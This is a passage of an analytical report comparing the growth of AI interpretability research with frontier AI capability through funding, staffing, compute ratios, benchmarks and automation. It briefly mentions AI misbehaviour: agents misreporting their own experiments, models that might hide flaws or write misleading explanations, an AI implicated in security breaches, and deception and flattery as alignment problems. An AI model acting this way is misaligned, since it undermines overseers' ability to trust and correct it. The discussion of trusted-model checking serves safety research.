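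The figure for December 2026 assumes that growth continued at one of two rates. Technical AI safety staff as a whole grew about 21% a year from 2010 to 2025, which would raise 122 positions to 155. The two interpretability counts imply that staff grew about 1.9-fold a year between April 2024 and September 2025, which would raise 167 positions to about 370. The faster rate is based on counts made in different ways, but Anthropic's team grew at about the same pace, from 17 to 40.

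### Who pays for the research

Staff numbers give a rough estimate of yearly spending from all funders. Assuming each position costs between $300,000 and $1 million a year, including overheads and a modest amount of compute, the field spent between about $40 million and $170 million in 2025. A company that gives its team a lot of compute could spend far more per position.

University groups and nonprofits had about 40 of the 122 positions. At $300,000 per position, these groups would need about $12 million a year, mostly from donors, universities and government grants.

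Investors have funded most of the remaining interpretability work outside the large developers. Mehta reports that Goodfire, founded in June 2024, raised $7 million in its first round that August, and that its competitor Tilde raised $8 million. Wisent, a smaller start-up, raised between £250,000 and £500,000. Sales could not have replaced this money at first. Goodfire charged at most $1.90 per million tokens for its tools and capped each customer at 50,000 tokens a minute, so a customer who used the full allowance continuously would have paid at most about $50,000 a year.

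By late 2026, at least one frontier developer had considered paying $5 billion or more for this expertise. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

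According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. Instead, it became one of four outside groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November. Its researchers will work inside OpenAI, mainly monitoring and debugging training runs for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If so, OpenAI's payments would become part of Goodfire's budget, which is another possible source of double counting.

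A price above $5 billion is at least 30 times the whole field's estimated spending in 2025, so money for interpretability is available when a developer urgently needs answers. That money might not go towards explaining more of a model, because a developer in the middle of an incident mostly wants a diagnosis.

Government support is harder to measure. The British government's AI Security Institute had about 50 technical staff in the 2025 tally, but the tally classes them as working on evaluations. In the United States, the National Security Commission on AI recommended more federal research money for interpretability in 2021, and the national AI research plan had done so in 2019. Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo, repeats that call and makes three proposals:

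- The government would make interpretability a strategic priority in its research plan, and Congress would fund it through grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy the resulting tools.
- Federal agencies would sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, which would look for weaknesses in systems intended for high-stakes use and try to fix them.
- Agencies buying AI would prefer systems that people can interpret, for example by treating poor understanding of a system as part of its cost.

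The memo gives no amount, so nobody can compare the plan with what companies already spend. The third proposal also needs a way to rank systems by how interpretable they are, which is difficult at present, according to the memo. The benchmark results support this, since random networks can score about as well as trained ones on some common measures. An agency that relied on such a measure might pay extra for a system that is no easier to interpret.

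### What frontier developers spend

OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which Epoch AI converts into the equivalent number of H100 chips.

| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.7 million |

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic reportedly spent about $6.5 billion on compute in 2025, just over 40% of OpenAI's total. Its spending reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. Across the industry, capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year.

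The interpretability field's estimated $40 million to $170 million is 0.2% to 0.8% of what OpenAI and Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. These percentages overstate interpretability's relative size because they compare a worldwide field with only two developers and leave out what those developers pay their staff. On the other hand, much of the developers' compute goes to serving customers, which does not make the next model more capable.

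### How the ratios have changed

The next table divides two measures of frontier compute by the number of interpretability positions. The size of these ratios depends heavily on which inputs are used, but whether they rise or fall is more reliable if the method stays the same. The chip figures for April 2024 and September 2025 are interpolated between OpenAI's year-end totals. The figure for December 2026 uses Epoch AI's suggestion of roughly fourfold growth that year.

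| Date | Positions | Largest known training run (FLOP) | FLOP per position | OpenAI's H100 equivalents per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 to 10 | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²² to 6 × 10²² | unknown |
| April 2024 | 50 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 3,000 |
| September 2025 | 122 to 167 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁴ | 6,600 to 9,000 |
| December 2026 | 155 to 370 | unknown | unknown | 18,000 to 44,000 |

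Training compute per position rose between 50-fold and 140-fold from 2020 to 2025. Even a large error in the head count would not turn this increase into a decrease. If the field had 500 full-time people in September 2025, three times the upper estimate, compute per position would still have risen at least 16-fold since 2020.

The change since 2024 is less certain. OpenAI's chips per position doubled or tripled between April 2024 and September 2025, but the ratio would have risen by only about a fifth if the field had already reached 300 people by the later date.

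The Gemma Scope interpretability dictionaries of August 2024 took more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, but only about 0.12% of the estimated training compute for Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of the period. If the Gemini estimate is off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the share is between 0.06% and 0.24%.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If OpenAI's chips ran at 40% of that rate, those it had at the end of 2024 could have done all of Gemma Scope's computation in a little over six minutes, and those it had a year later in about a minute and a half.

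Yet Gemma Scope used far more compute than earlier work. The largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained on their one-layer transformer in 2023 took about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the formula above, or 0.00003% of GPT-4's training compute. Within a year, the compute used by the largest published efforts had grown more than a thousandfold as a share of a frontier training run. Most of this growth was a one-time jump from toy models to commercial ones, like the jump in the size of the models researchers study. To keep a share of 0.12% when Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, a new collection would have needed twice GPT-3's training compute.

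### Why a small field can still make progress

Much interpretability research takes far less compute than training a model, so input ratios matter less than they would if the two took the same amount. Ameisen points out that researchers can study open-weight models without a cluster of a hundred chips, and can load some of them on a laptop. Amodei makes a similar point when encouraging academics to join the field. Researchers needed only one pair of prompts to find the direction for test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

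More work and compute do not guarantee a useful result. Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders after putting much work and compute into them in 2024. The effort produced public tools that many researchers now use, and a clear negative result has some value. But a chart of inputs would have shown interpretability speeding up in the same year that its main method disappointed the people using it.

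Input ratios also exaggerate how quickly frontier AI is outpacing interpretability. Training compute multiplies every year, but the capability index rises by a roughly constant number of points. If each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, a field whose inputs grow more slowly will not necessarily fall behind as fast as the input ratios grow.

Frontier spending may also slow down. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry, and continuing to quadruple their compute would mean more than doubling capital spending every year. Interpretability is too small a field to face this limit on chips.

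Interpretability research may run short of people before it runs short of money. An experienced researcher can supervise only a few newcomers, so a sudden increase in money might raise salaries or fund large experiments before it added many researchers.

Compute matters more for complete coverage than for detecting problems, since dictionaries for every layer of GPT-4 could take far more compute than training the model did. A small group with clever methods can find a feature for deception on a modest budget, but no group in the field has close to the budget needed to account for everything in a frontier model with current methods. The comparison of people, money and compute is therefore better evidence that complete coverage is far off than that problem detection is falling behind.

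### Should developers spend a fixed share on interpretability?

One response to the falling ratio would be to require developers to spend, say, 1% of their compute budget on interpretability. Spending on interpretability would then grow as fast as spending on the models. If the rule applied to every developer, none would lose ground by diverting chips that its rivals kept for training. Outsiders could also check a percentage more easily than a general promise to take interpretability seriously.

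Such a rule would be blunt, because 1% can be more money than the field could quickly turn into researchers and still be far less compute than full coverage would take. One per cent of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is $500 million, at least three times the estimate for the whole field in 2025. Even at $1 million a position, that would pay for 500 people, probably more than the field had. One per cent of the compute used to train Grok 4 would be enough for about 80 collections the size of Gemma Scope, but for less than half of a complete dictionary for a single layer of GPT-4.

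A fixed share would also encourage developers to relabel other work as interpretability. Anthropic's working group on interpretable architectures, for example, could count as interpretability or as model development, and a developer short of its target would have reason to count such a group as interpretability. Money spent on interpretability also can't go to other safety work. Even the Federation of American Scientists memo, which argues for more interpretability research, says that a strong safety strategy needs other evaluations and controls as well.

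Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability and warned competitors that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from it. He opposed requiring companies to examine their models' internals, at least for now, because it was unclear what a law should mandate. He preferred requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model.

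His commercial argument looks stronger since OpenAI approached Goodfire, but it works best for research that helps a company fix its own models. A company gains less from explaining the parts of a model that seem to work well, although showing that the model has no hidden flaws requires explaining those parts too. Public money and donations therefore probably do more good funding that work than funding debugging, which companies already have reason to pay for.

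Disclosure is a better first step than a fixed share. If each frontier developer published how many full-time interpretability staff it had and how much compute they used each year, outsiders could replace most of the estimates above with measurements. Developers would have to report research separately from routine monitoring of released models, because otherwise a company could double its reported spending by serving twice as many customers.

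## Combining the measurements into one comparison

Depending on the measurement, interpretability has advanced much faster than frontier AI since 2023, roughly kept pace with it, or fallen further behind. Accurate figures can support any of these conclusions, so to combine them fairly, a reader has to choose the dates and units and define the gap before looking at the results.

### A procedure for unlike series

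Both series should start on the same date and end on the day of the comparison, even if the latest interpretability record is two years old, because frontier models have kept growing since then. The next choice is between lag, coverage and the amount left unexplained.

Counts with a natural zero, such as features, neurons, people or FLOP, can then become yearly growth factors:

yearly factor = (later value ÷ earlier value)^(1 ÷ years)

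A count that rises from 100 to 800 in three years doubles every year. For the reasons given earlier, we keep ECI growth in points per year and report each percentage separately, with the ECI score of the model it describes.

### The same record worked three ways

The main dictionary for the one-layer transformer of October 2023 had 4,096 features. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, in May 2024, had 33.6 million, about 8,200 times as many. Frontier training compute grew less than threefold over the same seven and a half months. Annualising the growth in dictionary size gives a factor of more than a million, but the period is too short for an annual rate to be meaningful.

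None of the later collections described above contains a larger dictionary, so a fair comparison runs to December 2026. If compute grew fivefold a year, it would rise about 160-fold over those 38 months.

| Start | End | Growth | Yearly factor | Growth ÷ compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (main dictionary) | 33.6 million | 8,200x | 17 | 50 |
| 131,072 (largest dictionary) | 33.6 million | 256x | 5.8 | 1.6 |
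| 131,072 (largest dictionary) | 15 million live features | at least 114x | at least 4.5 | at least 0.7 |

The first row compares the dictionary that researchers studied most closely in 2023 with the largest one they trained in 2024. The second row compares the largest dictionary from each year. The last row uses the GPT-4 dictionary without its dead features, and its growth figure is a minimum because some features in the 2023 dictionary may also have been dead. A fiftyfold lead has shrunk to rough equality, though the compute figure for 2026 is partly an extrapolation.

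Variance explained has not risen comparably. It was at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and 74.3% for Qwen3-8B in 2026. The newer dictionary had far fewer active features per token, which makes its result more impressive, but an 8-billion-parameter model is also a much easier target.

OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 shows how both results can be true. With 50 active features per token, going from 4,096 features to 33.6 million would raise the variance explained from 44% to 74%. The error that more features can remove would fall fivefold, but 19% of the variance would stay unexplained however many features were added.

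A third comparison uses the number of neurons a model needs on each token. In inneratom-ai's study, the largest Gemma 3 model needed 286,000 neurons and the smallest about 14,000, although the largest needed a smaller share of its total. These figures compare sizes rather than dates, so they give no yearly factor, but they do show how the work of explaining a model grows with its size. If researchers could explain 90% of the needed neurons in both models, about 1,400 would remain unexplained in the smallest and 28,600 in the largest. To leave only 1,400 unexplained in the largest, they would have to explain 99.5%. The increase also varies between model families. A tenfold rise in parameters raises the number of neurons needed about 4.5-fold at Gemma's rate and less than twofold at Granite's.

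Dictionary size measures what researchers produce but does not account for how much there is to find. Variance explained does account for this, but it cannot exceed 100%, so even an excellent method appears to progress slowly compared with compute. The neuron count measures how much there is to explain, which grows with the model regardless of what researchers do. The amount left unexplained matters most for a claim that a model has no hidden flaw. A developer trying to catch a known problem can mostly ignore all three measurements and look at detection rates.

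### Errors that distort a trend

Definitions often change partway through a series. OpenAI's 1.7% and Cammarata's 90% use different definitions, and Shone and Dunlap have since added another, judging a neuron by what it contributes to the output. Even within one definition, Cammarata notes, the number depends on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. To correct for a change in definition, researchers can apply the old and new definitions to the same model in the year of the change. If the old one gives 20% and the new one 60%, readers will know that 40 points came from the definition.

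Researchers also abandon methods before anyone has measured them for long. They published ever-larger dictionaries for about eight months. Nanda, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind then turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, and Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a similar move. New tools tend to improve quickly at first, so researchers who change tools every year or two can always point to rapid progress, but they never use one long enough to see its progress slow. Someone should keep applying one old method to a new model each year, even when better methods exist.

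Selective publication can raise the best published score even when nothing has improved. Suppose every team using a method gets a score that varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and only the best score is published. That score will typically be about 8 points above the average with ten teams and about 13 points above it with 100. A tenfold increase in the number of teams could therefore raise the published score by about five points through chance alone.

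Secrecy affects both sides of the comparison. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results from Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by one sudden jump in otherwise steady progress. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. Epoch AI's straight line of 14 points a year may therefore miss part of a recent speed-up. On the interpretability side, testingthewaters writes that nobody outside the companies knows whether the new neuron results apply to models with unpublished architectures.

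When measuring progress in explaining model behaviour, it is easy to compare a best case with an average by mistake. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In 2026, Patel and colleagues found the intermediate step on 97 of 100 questions about capitals. The later figure comes from a single kind of question that already suited the method, so plotting the two together would wrongly suggest that success nearly quadrupled in a year.

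### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

AI now speeds up both interpretability and capabilities research, but the speedup is better measured for capabilities. In the eleven weeks to 29 October 2026, METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

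The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, which is arguably the better figure for frontier AI as a whole. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

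METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that means the rate without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself.

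Outsiders can check little of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. That split would have been one of the most useful figures for judging whether safety research, including interpretability, is accelerating too.

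Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the speed-up in researchers' own work may be much larger than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. At the rates given earlier, effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, with fivefold growth from training compute and tenfold from software. Doubling that pace means growing 2,500-fold a year (50 × 50). If training compute still grows only fivefold, software has to contribute 500-fold growth, which is about 2.7 times its old pace, since 10^2.7 is about 500.

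Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's final estimate is roughly ten times as much labour, with wide uncertainty. Informal reports from Anthropic staff roughly agree, at about twelvefold, but they are weak evidence.

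METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagrees with Anthropic about timing. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### What agents can do in interpretability

No comparable estimate exists for the pace of interpretability research. Some systems do parts of the work. Tigges and colleagues used agents that ran experiments on neurons before describing them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) splits the job between an agent that finds features and another that explains them. The second agent proposes an explanation, writes test cases (24 by default) and revises the explanation based on the results.

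Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, measured how well agents do this compared with experts. Each of 20 tasks names a concept, such as text written in Portuguese, and asks for the best matching feature among the 131,072 in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The agent writes its own test passages, sees which features they activate, and submits one feature. The benchmark compares that feature with one that experts selected:

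- The rank score measures how strongly the feature activates compared with the rest of the dictionary. If the agent's feature ranks 30th on average and the expert's 10th, the agent scores 50 and the expert 100.
- The activation score measures how well the feature separates the concept from similar material, such as English text about Portuguese.
- The steering score measures how much strengthening the feature moves the model's output towards the concept.

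| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |

The agents nearly match experts at finding a feature that responds to the right text, but do much worse at finding one that changes what the model writes. They often misread their own measurements. The steering comparison is slightly uneven, because Tan and colleagues recalibrated the strength of the agents' features to avoid garbled output but used a fixed strength for the experts' features.

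Models with higher general capability tended to do better on the benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This gives some reason to expect that interpretability agents will improve as frontier models do. But all the agents worked on Gemma 2 9B, a model from 2024. The benchmark also has only one round of results, so it does not yet measure improvement over time.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a clearer gain in the neighbouring field of alignment. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents trained. Starting the agents from human ideas did not help. This is good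 evidence that agents can do useful safety research when public benchmarks define success, but interpretability mostly lacks such benchmarks.

### When automation would narrow or widen the gap

The best reason to expect automation to help interpretability more is that much of the research needs little compute. In the kind of model Cotra uses, ten times as much labour multiplies the pace of research by 10^0.5, or about 3.2, when labour has half the weight. If labour had 80% of the weight in interpretability, the multiplier would be 10^0.8, or about 6.3.

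This advantage could disappear if people still have to verify the results at the old speed, even if agents make most interpretability work ten times as fast.

| Share of the original work that people still do | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3x |
| 25% | 3.1x |
| 50% | 1.8x |

In the last row, interpretability speeds up slightly less than capabilities did in METR's main estimate. Even if it sped up as much, the ratio between the two rates would stay the same, so an existing gap would not close.

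The case for automating interpretability in *Prospects for Alignment Automation* likewise depends on automatic verification, which is hard to arrange. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* warns that agents' findings can vary between runs, that equally valid explanations may differ in their level of detail, and that there is often no clear right answer. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, describes a system that checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether its findings extend to new cases. For example, the system found agents claiming to have removed a component when their code showed otherwise. The talk also concedes that researchers still lack the tools to evaluate the automated evaluators.

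Explanations are harder to trust when the explainer is as capable as the model it explains, because a model that hides a flaw might also write misleading explanations. One remedy would be to have a weaker, trusted model check them. tsogt argues in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* that weaker models can interpret larger ones, citing the hypothesis that different models converge on similar representations. Most of the evidence so far comes from stronger models interpreting weaker ones. GPT-4 described neurons in GPT-2 XL, and the agents in SAEScientist-Bench studied a much older and smaller model.

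It is somewhat plausible that a weaker model could check a stronger model's explanations, because checking is easier than explaining. Given a description of what a neuron does, the weaker model only has to predict the neuron's activations on new text, and ordinary code can then compare the predictions with the real values. This would fail if the description concerned something the weaker model cannot recognise, such as a subtle step in an advanced proof. Researchers could test the limit by planting errors in a strong model's explanations and recording how many each weaker model catches. If the catch rate stays high when the checker is 20 or 30 ECI points behind, automation could safely narrow the gap between interpretability and frontier AI. If the rate falls quickly, developers would get more explanations but have less reason to believe them.

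Automation could also widen the gap by changing the systems that need explaining. If agents help developers move to new architectures, researchers may have to rebuild their interpretability tools, even if those tools had caught up with the old architecture.

### A scorecard to update each year

This scorecard keeps different kinds of measurement on separate lines. The entries are starting values for December 2026.

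| Line | Entry | Sign of catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | ECI rising 14 points a year | None; the other lines refer to it |
| Lag for dictionaries covering all layers | About 3 months, open-weight models up to 35 billion parameters | The same lag on a model nearer the frontier |
| Variance explained, with 32,000 features and 32 active | 74.3% in Qwen3-8B | The same share in a model nearer the frontier |
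| Neurons needed per token | 286,000 in Gemma 3 27B | Fewer of them without a tested explanation |
| Behaviours explained, from a random sample of real prompts | Not measured | A higher share on each year's new sample |
| Finding circuits (MIB, harder science questions; 0 is best) | 0.18 on Llama 3.1 8B | An equal or better score on a newer, larger model |
| Serious incidents that internal tools found first | 0 of the 5 described above | A higher share |
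| Full-time interpretability positions | 155 to 370 | Less frontier compute per position |
| Best agent against experts on SAEScientist-Bench | 65.8 against 85.6 | A smaller difference on a newer model |
| Research speed-up from all causes | 1.9x for capabilities at Anthropic; not measured for interpretability | A larger figure for interpretability |

Each entry needs a date, a source and the ECI score of the model studied, if it has one. Quantities that no one has measured should stay on the card, marked "Not measured", because leaving them out would hide the weakest areas. Adding the entries into one total would be a mistake, since the result would depend largely on the weights chosen.

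The tests behind the frontier line will also need updating. Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. When scores reach a benchmark's ceiling, the frontier appears to slow down even if models are still improving, which makes interpretability appear to catch up. Whoever updates the card should add harder tests before the old ones reach their ceiling, and run both for at least a year.
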